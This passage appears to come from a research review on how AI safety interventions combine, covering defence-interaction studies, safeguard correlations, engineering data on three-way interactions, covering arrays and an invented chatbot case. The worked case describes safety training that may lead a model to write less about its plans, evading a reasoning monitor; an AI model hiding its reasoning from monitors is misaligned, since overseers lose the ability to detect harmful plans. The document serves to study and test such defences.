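In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) ran a wider search, but on image classifiers. They got 11 of 35 published defences working in shared software and tested more than 700 combinations on a small network. For each defence, the software compares combinations with and without it, then traces any difference to the smallest combination where that difference appears.

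Earlier studies had covered 15 of the pairs. On 13 of these, Landseer agreed with at least one earlier study, and on three it contradicted at least one. For example, it found that adversarial training interfered with explanations of the model's decisions, whereas Duddu and colleagues had reported no conflict. The two groups used different explanation methods, images and networks.

In Landseer's clearest three-way result, the order of two defences made a notable difference only when a third was present. One of the two removes suspicious records from the training data, and the other adds a watermark to the data. With adversarial training as the third defence, removing the suspicious records first improved detection of the watermark by more than 5%. Even a directed matrix would miss this, because its two entries for the pair, one for each order, would be about the same.

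The results for larger combinations are less convincing. Adding either a method of explaining the model's decisions or a method of identifying stolen copies to one set of five defences apparently made the model much more robust, though neither method is meant to change the model. The set of five had also scored lower on robustness than the same set with one defence removed. A single unusually low robustness score for the set of five would produce all three results. Sharma and colleagues also count a 2% change as interference, although they accept differences of up to 3% as normal variation when reproducing published results.

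Landseer doesn't report how many of the 700 combinations had a conflict that was absent from every smaller combination within them. It therefore provides examples of larger interactions, but no rate to compare with the rates for agents.

### When single results predict the pairs

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) suggests that a table of pairs can sometimes add very little. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards meant to stop a language model from answering harmful requests. They ran the same 800 prompts through the model with each safeguard separately and with none. For each safeguard, they calculated the correlation between its failures and those of the unprotected model. A correlation of 1 means that the safeguard had no meaningful effect, and a lower correlation means that it had a larger one.

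They then calculated how strongly the failures of each pair of safeguards were correlated. For 18 of the 21 pairs, the lower of the two safeguards' individual figures predicted the correlation to within 0.04. A team that already had the seven individual figures would have learned almost nothing more from the 21 pairwise correlations.

This is because four of the safeguards left nearly all of the model's answers unchanged, so comparing one of them with an active safeguard is much the same as comparing the active safeguard with no protection. On a second model, where more of the safeguards had an effect, the prediction was wrong by as much as 0.22. These are also correlations between safeguards running separately, so they don't show what happens when two run together.

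Alotaibi and Ahmed ran all seven safeguards together. The full set refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, although only 60 of the 100 were refused by at least one safeguard on its own. The other 23 refusals must come from an interaction. That interaction could involve only two safeguards, though, because the researchers didn't test pairs on harmless requests, and two of the safeguards change how the model writes its answer.

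Their evidence on harmful requests is weaker. Without the strongest safeguard, the other six together let through 57% of attacks, compared with 47% predicted from their separate results. The prediction counts an attack as successful only if separate attempts against all six safeguards succeeded, but each attempt depends partly on luck. Attacks on the unprotected model succeeded 74% of the time, and the results of repeated attempts had a correlation of 0.62. Two attempts would therefore both succeed on about

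0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

of requests. That is 7 points below 74% with no safeguards present. For the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested in the same way, the gap between the real and predicted rates was between 7 and 9 points, so luck could explain most of it.

### What other fields have found

Engineers have much more data on how often three factors interact. *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application* (Li, 2006) analysed 113 sets of results from 46 published experiments. Each experiment had between three and seven factors with two settings each, and tested every combination. Li called an effect "active" if it was large enough to stand out from the noise.

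| Type of effect | Possible | Active | Share active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Single factor** | 410 | 170 | 41% |
| **Two-way interaction** | 569 | 63 | 11% |
| **Three-way interaction** | 383 | 26 | 6.8% |
| **Four-way interaction** | 141 | 4 | 2.8% |

Interactions also tended to be smaller than single effects. The median single effect was about four times as large as the median two-way interaction, which was more than twice as large as the median three-way interaction. There were many exceptions, including an experiment on the power that a disengaged clutch wastes, where nine of the 21 two-way interactions and seven of the 35 three-way interactions were active.

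Li's figures may be too high for engineering in general. Experimenters often drop factors that seem unimportant before they run a full experiment, which leaves the ones most likely to have effects. Some of the effects counted as active will also be false positives.

Three-way interactions were much more common among factors that mattered individually. When all three factors had active single effects, 15% of their three-way interactions were active, compared with 1.2% when none did. The eligible triples in the agent study are closer to the second group, since no update was unsafe by itself. But an update can test as safe and still slightly increase risk, so the comparison is loose.

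Software engineers count failures instead of effects. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, asked how many conditions have to occur together to trigger a fault. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is set to 20 minutes, the answer is two. They analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies:

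| Software | Failures that one or two conditions could trigger | Most conditions needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Medical devices (109 recalls)** | 97% | 4 |
| **Web browser and web server** | more than 70% | 6 |

Only three of the 109 recalls needed more than two conditions, whereas up to 30% of the browser and server failures did. In planning software for a NASA spacecraft, testing every pair of input values found more than 80% of some types of bug, but only about half of the bugs in the program's engine and interface.

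None of the failures that Kuhn and colleagues reviewed needed more than six conditions to trigger them, and most needed only one. NIST's *Our Research Program* reports that later work on thousands of failures found the same limit of six in all or nearly all cases. This is good evidence that software testers can usually stop well short of testing every combination, but weaker evidence that they can stop at pairs.

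The evidence from software may also not carry over to training AI models. Kuhn and colleagues warn that testing combinations may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on a sequence of events. Training is also a sequence of events, and the order in which a team applies defences can change the result.

The percentages from the two fields can't be compared directly, because Li's 6.8% is the share of possible triples that had an active effect, while the 3% for medical-device recalls is the share of known failures that needed three or more conditions. A device with 20 settings has 190 pairs of settings and 1,140 triples, so a very small failure rate per triple could still account for 3% of its failures.

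### Are three-way interactions rare enough to ignore?

The case for ignoring interactions of three or more is reasonable. Three-way interactions are rarer than two-way ones in all of these measurements, and in Li's data they are usually smaller. A team that can run only a few tests will probably find more problems by testing pairs than by testing the same number of triples.

The number of triples grows faster than the number of pairs, and n components have (n − 2)/3 times as many triples as pairs. Ten components have 45 pairs and 120 triples, so three-way failures will outnumber two-way failures if the rate per triple is more than three eighths of the rate per pair.

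If r is the failure rate per triple, we expect 120r failures among ten components. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − r)¹²⁰

The two measured rates for triples then give:

| Rates taken from | Expected unsafe pairs (of 45) | Expected unsafe triples (of 120) | Chance of at least one unsafe triple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **AgentDojo** | 6.3 | 13.0 | more than 99.9% |
| **Agent Security Bench** | 0.7 | 0.6 | 46% |

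At the lower rate, 99.5% of triples are safe, but a team with ten components still has an almost even chance of at least one unsafe triple. That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on three failures. The data are compatible with a chance anywhere from 12% to 84%.

Li's rates lead to a similar result for effects of any kind, harmful or not. Ten factors would have about five active two-way interactions and eight three-way ones.

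The calculation for agents makes several assumptions:

- **Independence.** The formula assumes that one unsafe triple makes another no more likely. But each component belongs to 36 of the 120 triples, so one troublesome component could spoil many of them. The expected number of failures would stay the same, but they would be concentrated in fewer systems, and the chance of having at least one would be lower.
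- **Eligibility.** The rates apply only to triples whose single updates and pairs have all passed. On AgentDojo, only 138 of 540 triples qualified. If the same share of the 120 qualified, we would expect about 3.3 irreducible failures instead of 13. The other triples would not necessarily be safe, since some would contain an unsafe pair or an unsafe single update.
- **Mixed components.** Each triple in the study had one update of each kind. Ten updates made up of three memories, four prompts and three tools would form only 36 such triples. Nobody measured the rate for, say, three prompts.
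- **One request.** Each case in the study involved a single request. A triple that is safe for one request might fail on another, so an agent that handles thousands of requests has more chances to fail than the table suggests.

The first three assumptions tend to make the table's estimates too high, and the fourth tends to make them too low. The table therefore illustrates how small rates add up and is not a forecast for any particular agent.

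Whether to test triples also depends on how much a missed failure would cost. Suppose a test always reveals an unsafe triple, and an untested unsafe triple always causes harm. Testing then saves money on average if the harm costs more than 1/r times as much as the test, where r is the fraction of tested triples that are unsafe. This threshold is about nine times the cost of the test at the AgentDojo rate and about 193 times at the lower rate.

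An agent that shuts down a system or publishes private records could easily meet the second threshold, while one that miscalculates a refund might not. Zhang and colleagues don't describe the 18 unsafe triples individually, so it is hard to judge how much harm each would have done.

The complexity of a failure's cause doesn't determine how serious the failure is. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the Ariane 5 rocket was lost because of a software error triggered by a single condition, a higher horizontal speed than its predecessor's. That is a good reason to test single components and pairs first.

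A team with a small system might reasonably stop after checking pairs, but it needs some idea of its own failure rate first. Four interventions form only four triples, and the chance that at least one of them is unsafe is about 2% at the lower rate and 37% at the higher rate.

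## What should a team record and test instead?

A team with three on/off interventions can build and test all eight combinations, so it doesn't need a table to predict how they behave together. With six interventions there are 64 combinations, and most teams will have to choose which to test and how to record the results. The options below differ in how much work they take and what they miss. The estimates of work assume six interventions and four properties. A "build" is one version of the system with particular interventions switched on.

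| Record | What it keeps | Cost | What it still misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Directed matrix of interventions** | Which intervention weakens which | 30 cells from 22 builds | Failures that need three interventions |
| **Interventions against properties** | The side effects of each intervention alone | 24 cells from 7 builds | Anything that happens only in combination |
| **Table routed through shared factors** | A reason for each sign, and predictions for untested pairs | 100 entries with ten factors | Effects that run through a factor nobody has listed |
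| **Hypergraph of known joint failures** | Failures of any number of interventions together | One entry per known failure | Every failure that nobody has found yet |
| **Test of the final combination** | How the actual system behaves | 1 build, repeated after each change | Which intervention caused a failure |

The table of interventions against properties takes the least effort of any way to find side effects, so it is a sensible place to start. But it can mislead a team about combinations. For example, in the tests by Meng and colleagues, the privacy defence RMU had a small safety benefit on its own but did harm when applied after DPO. The table would include only the benefit. A directed matrix would also show the harm, because the team would have to apply RMU after DPO to fill in that entry.

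A table of factors could in principle predict such reversals, but researchers have not identified most of the factors for language models. Only testing the final combination can reveal a failure of all six interventions together, and it requires one build. Every team should do it, although it can only reveal failures that the tests trigger. Those tests should include combined attacks, since *Deployment Concerns in Machine Learning Systems*, a University of Waterloo thesis, points out that colluding attackers can use one attack to amplify another.

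### Pairs in a risk assessment

Nuclear and aerospace engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to general-purpose AI systems. It divides a system into four kinds of "aspects": its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its affordances (such as access to tools) and the parts of society or nature that it could harm.

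Assessors first consider each aspect alone. They can then work through the columns of an Aspect Interaction Matrix and ask three questions about each pair:

- Could the two aspects together open a path to harm that neither opens alone?
- Could they amplify a risk that already exists?
- Could they change the nature of a risk?

If the answer to any of these is yes, the assessors write a new scenario that explains the mechanism. They give it the highest severity (on a six-level scale) and likelihood (on a nine-level scale) they consider reasonable, and a spreadsheet converts the two into a risk level from 0 to 9. They also record their assumptions, the quality of their evidence and how much the estimate depends on each assumption.

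This procedure avoids some problems of a table of signs. A cell leads to a written explanation that a colleague can dispute. The spreadsheet reports the highest risk level instead of an average, so a harmless pair can't cancel out a dangerous one. It also keeps the results for pairs separate from those for single aspects. The pair analysis is optional, but five of the eleven assessment protocols include it, including the one Wisakanto and colleagues recommend for standard use.

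In one example from Wisakanto and colleagues, an AI system has advanced logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer system. Together these could let it plan sophisticated attacks that no two of them would allow. The researchers advise against going through every group of three or more, because the number of groups grows too fast. They recommend a catalogue of threats that people already know about or can imagine.

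Their taxonomy shows why. Its ten groups of aspects form 45 pairs and 120 triples, and the roughly 60 individual aspects in those groups form about 1,800 pairs and 35,000 triples. At ten minutes each, those pairs would take about 300 hours and the triples nearly 6,000.

The effort required is a good reason not to examine every triple, but a catalogue may still miss the important ones. Zhang and colleagues found unsafe triples among ordinary updates that nobody designed to cause harm, and it is hard to see how anyone would have listed those triples in advance. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest hypergraphs and Bayesian networks as future work. A Bayesian network is a diagram that gives the probability of each event given the events that lead to it. When they published, the spreadsheet was an early version in its first user tests, and they had not yet released case studies. Nobody has shown how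 many real risks the pair analysis finds.

The rows of this matrix also aren't properties such as robustness or oversight. The matrix can help a team find dangerous combinations, but it doesn't measure how much of one property the team gives up to improve another.

### What Amulet automates

Amulet, the software library by Waheed and colleagues, replaces some of this expert judgment with measurement. Its attacks, defences and metrics share a common format, so a user can train a model with a defence against one risk, test it with an attack that targets another, and measure the result. Waheed and colleagues examined eleven earlier libraries and found none that could do this across security, privacy and fairness.

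The common format also makes the library easier to extend. Waheed and colleagues added language models by writing three new modules, without changing the existing ones. Their differential privacy code, which they had tested only on images and tables, then worked on a language model with three billion parameters.

In one example run, ONION, a word-deleting defence built to stop backdoor attacks, cut an attack's success rate from 98% to about 8% and lowered accuracy by one or two points. Differential privacy's side benefit against the same attack was less dependable because it fades as the number of doctored records grows. With 673 doctored records, it halved the attack's success rate. A single matrix entry for differential privacy and backdoor attacks would therefore mostly reflect how many records the researchers chose to doctor.

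Other runs concerned model theft, in which an attacker trains a copy on the answers of someone else's model. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the copy and the original agree. Waheed and colleagues compared several strengths of adversarial training and concluded that it often increases fidelity, which may make theft easier. That experiment has no fidelity figure for an undefended model, but a separate experiment on the same four datasets does:

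| Dataset | Undefended | Weakest adversarial training | Strongest adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Census records** | 99.1% | 95.3% | 98.3% |
| **Clothing images** | 92.9% | 92.4% | 96.2% |
| **Face images** | 94.6% | 87.9% | 99.7% |
| **CIFAR10 (small photographs)** | 86.5% | 83.9% | 86.8% |

The weakest training lowered fidelity on every dataset compared with no defence. Only two of the eight changes exceed the five points that Waheed and colleagues treat as ordinary variation, and those two, both for face images, have opposite signs. The comparison is rough, because the undefended models in the two experiments differed in accuracy by up to three points, but it still shows that a team needs to record the defence's strength and the baseline alongside the sign of any interaction.

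The choice of measure also matters. At the strongest setting, the face model's own accuracy fell from 83% to 66%, and the thief got a nearly perfect copy of this much worse model. It is debatable whether that counts as greater vulnerability to theft.

Some effects were more consistent. Removing up to 40% of the training records as outliers made models less accurate but never changed fidelity by five points or more.

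Amulet can't yet combine two defences that both act during training, such as adversarial training and differential privacy. A team can therefore use it to fill in a table of how each intervention affects each property, but not a directed matrix of training methods.

### A worked case

Suppose a team plans to add three interventions to a chatbot: an extra step of safety training, a filter that blocks suspicious prompts, and a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning and stops the answer if it finds a harmful plan. (All the results in this case are invented.) The team expects each safeguard to catch some of what the others miss, so it might draw this:

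| | Training | Filter | Monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Training** | | + | + |
| **Filter** | | | + |
| **Monitor** | | | |

It then tests all eight builds with 1,000 dangerous prompts each and counts the harmful answers that reach the user:

| Interventions | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- |
| **None** | 400 |
| **Training** | 200 |
| **Filter** | 240 |
| **Monitor** | 160 |
| **Training and filter** | 120 |
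| **Training and monitor** | 120 |
| **Filter and monitor** | 100 |
| **All three** | 110 |

The monitor stops 240 of 400 harmful answers (60%) when used alone, but only 80 of 200 (40%) after the safety training. The training may have taught the model to write less about its plans, as happened at Google when a penalty accidentally applied to a model's reasoning.

The plus for training and monitor is not exactly wrong, since the two together do better than either alone. But it hides the damage to the monitor. A fuller record of the pairs would look like this:

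| Effect | Result | Order | Model and measure | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Training on monitor** | Monitor catches 40% instead of 60% | Team tuned the monitor before training | Current model, attacks in English | One training run |
| **Monitor on training** | None | Could change if the monitor's verdicts became a training signal | Any model | Follows from the design |
| **Filter on monitor** | Monitor catches 58% instead of 60% | Doesn't matter | Current model, attacks in English | Too small to tell from noise |
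| **Monitor on filter** | None | Doesn't matter | Any model | Follows from the design |
| **Training on filter** | None, because the filter reads only prompts | Doesn't matter | Any model | Follows from the design |
| **Filter on training** | Training halves harmful answers with or without the filter | Doesn't matter | Current model, attacks in English | One training run |

The order column shows that the team tuned the monitor on the old model. The team could easily tune it again on the newly trained model to see whether the catch rate recovers. Without that column, a colleague might take the 40% as evidence of a permanent conflict between safety training and monitoring.

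Below the table, the team lists the triples it needs to test, with a reason for each:

- **Training, filter and monitor.** This is the planned system. The team has tested it, and the result is discussed below.
- **Training, monitor and compression.** The company will serve a compressed model, and Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that compression can undo earlier changes to a model.
- **Filter, monitor and memory.** A user could store half of a dangerous request in the chatbot's memory, where the filter doesn't look.

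The planned system let through 110 harmful answers, while the filter and monitor without the training let through 100. The difference is within the noise, so the training added no detectable protection once the other two were in place. The team might still keep the training in case the monitor fails, since it halves harmful answers when there is no monitor. The team should also count how many harmless requests each build refuses, because safeguards that work well together against attacks can still make a chatbot much less useful.

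### The cost of testing six interventions

With six interventions, the team can no longer test everything so easily. The number of builds depends on how far it goes and on whether order matters:

| What the team tests | Order doesn't matter | Order matters for all six |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **None and singles** | 7 | 7 |
| **None, singles and pairs** | 22 | 37 |
| **None, singles, pairs and triples** | 42 | 157 |
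| **Every combination** | 64 | 1,957 |

The right-hand column applies when all six are training steps. Filters and monitors act on a finished model, so a project usually falls between the two columns.

Software testers often save effort with a covering array, which is a list of tests that change several settings at once. An array for pairs includes every setting of every pair: both on, both off, and each one on without the other. An array for triples does the same for all eight settings of every triple. These two arrays cover six interventions, A to F:

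| Array | Interventions switched on in each build |
| --- | --- |
| **Pairs (6 builds)** | none, ABE, ACDE, ACDF, BCF, BDEF |
| **Triples (12 builds)** | none, AE, DF, ABC, ABF, BCD, BDE, CEF, ACDE, ACDF, BCEF, ABDEF |

In the first array, for example, A and B are both on in ABE, only A is on in ACDE, only B is on in BCF, and neither is on in the first build.

No array for pairs of these six interventions can be smaller. According to *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays*, mathematicians have worked out exactly how many on/off settings k an array of N tests can handle:

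k = C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. Five tests can cover only four interventions, while six can cover ten. *Covering arrays* (Dwyer and Stevens, 2022) provides free software that builds arrays from this formula.

The minimum for triples follows from the same result. In any array for triples, the builds with A on must cover every pair of the other five interventions, which takes at least six builds. So must the builds with A off, so the array needs at least 12 builds. NIST explains that the minimum is unknown for most other cases. Testers look up the smallest known arrays in mathematician Charles Colbourn's tables, which *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025) describes as an overview of the state of the art.

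A covering array works best when a failure is obvious and happens every time. Suppose only the build ABE fails, and failures come only from interventions that are switched on. The successful builds rule out A, B and E alone, A with E, and B with E. The cause must be either A with B or all three, and one more build with only A and B will settle which. If the system fails only when A, B and C are all on, only the second array detects the failure.

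Arrays are much less useful for measuring effects. For six interventions, a team needs at least 22 results to estimate the baseline, the six single effects and the 15 pair interactions, but these arrays provide only 6 or 12. One intervention can also hide a fault in another. For example, a build might pass only because a strong filter keeps dangerous prompts from reaching a badly trained model.

Testing order requires more builds here too. If all six interventions are training steps, the team can run each build twice, once with its interventions in alphabetical order and once in reverse. That tests every pair in both orders with 11 builds instead of 6, since the build with no interventions has no order to reverse. Testing triples in every order would take more builds, because each triple has six possible orders.

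A team's existing tests may already provide some of this coverage. *NIST's Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes how to count the combinations that a set of tests includes, even if nobody designed it as a covering array. Suppose a team has tested its model with no interventions, with each of the six alone, and with all six together. Those eight builds include every setting of every pair, but only five of the eight settings of each triple, because they never have exactly two of the three interventions switched on. If the full system fails, these tests give little idea which pair is responsible, even though they cover every pair.

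### Testing the table's predictions

A team should use a table for decisions only if the table predicts, more accurately than a simple rule, the results of combinations that the team left out when filling it in.

The chatbot team can try this with its three interventions. It pretends not to know the result for all three together and predicts it from the other seven. If there is no three-way interaction on the multiplicative scale, the predicted share of harmful answers is

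f(111) = f(110) × f(101) × f(011) × f(000) / [f(100) × f(010) × f(001)]

This gives 0.12 × 0.12 × 0.10 × 0.40 / (0.20 × 0.24 × 0.16) = 0.075, or 75 harmful answers per 1,000 prompts. The team can compare that with two rules that don't use the pair interactions:

| Method | Predicted | Measured | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Multiply the three separate effects** | 48 | 110 | 62 |
| **Use the pair interactions** | 75 | 110 | 35 |
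| **Assume the third intervention adds nothing to the best pair** | 100 | 110 | 10 |

Using the pair interactions gives a better estimate than multiplying the separate effects, but the crudest rule gives the closest estimate. The error of 35 is about twice its standard error, so there is probably a three-way interaction, although the error could be due to chance.

One combination is far too few to judge a table. With six interventions, a team could fill in its table from the 22 builds that use at most two of them, then test ten larger combinations chosen at random. That makes 32 builds, half the 64 needed to test every combination. The team should write down every prediction before it runs the tests, then compare the average error of each method. If it wants to use the table for a new model, it should run some of the ten tests on that model.

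If a table marks combinations only as safe or unsafe, teams should measure the share of failures it predicts and count its false alarms. Overall accuracy can mislead because failures can be rare. On Agent Security Bench, a rule that called every eligible triple safe would have been right 99.5% of the time and found none of the failures. Duddu and colleagues compared Def\Con with a simpler rule on newly tested pairs, but not yet on larger combinations.

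### What a rough table is good for

Many teams would say they want the table only to start a discussion, not to calculate anything from it. A rough table can do that, as the roof of a house of quality does. It can also help a team decide which pair to test first and see where nobody has evidence. In the worked case, even the table with three plus signs would have been useful if it had prompted the people who run the monitor to ask whether the new training would change the model's written reasoning.

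For this purpose, the most useful improvement is to distinguish "no effect" from "not tested", which a blank cell doesn't do.

A rough table isn't enough to approve a release, choose the order of two training steps or remove a safeguard because another one seems to make it redundant. Those decisions depend on effect sizes and combinations of measures that the table doesn't contain. The chatbot team needed only eight builds to learn that its extra training added no detectable protection beyond what the filter and monitor already provided.
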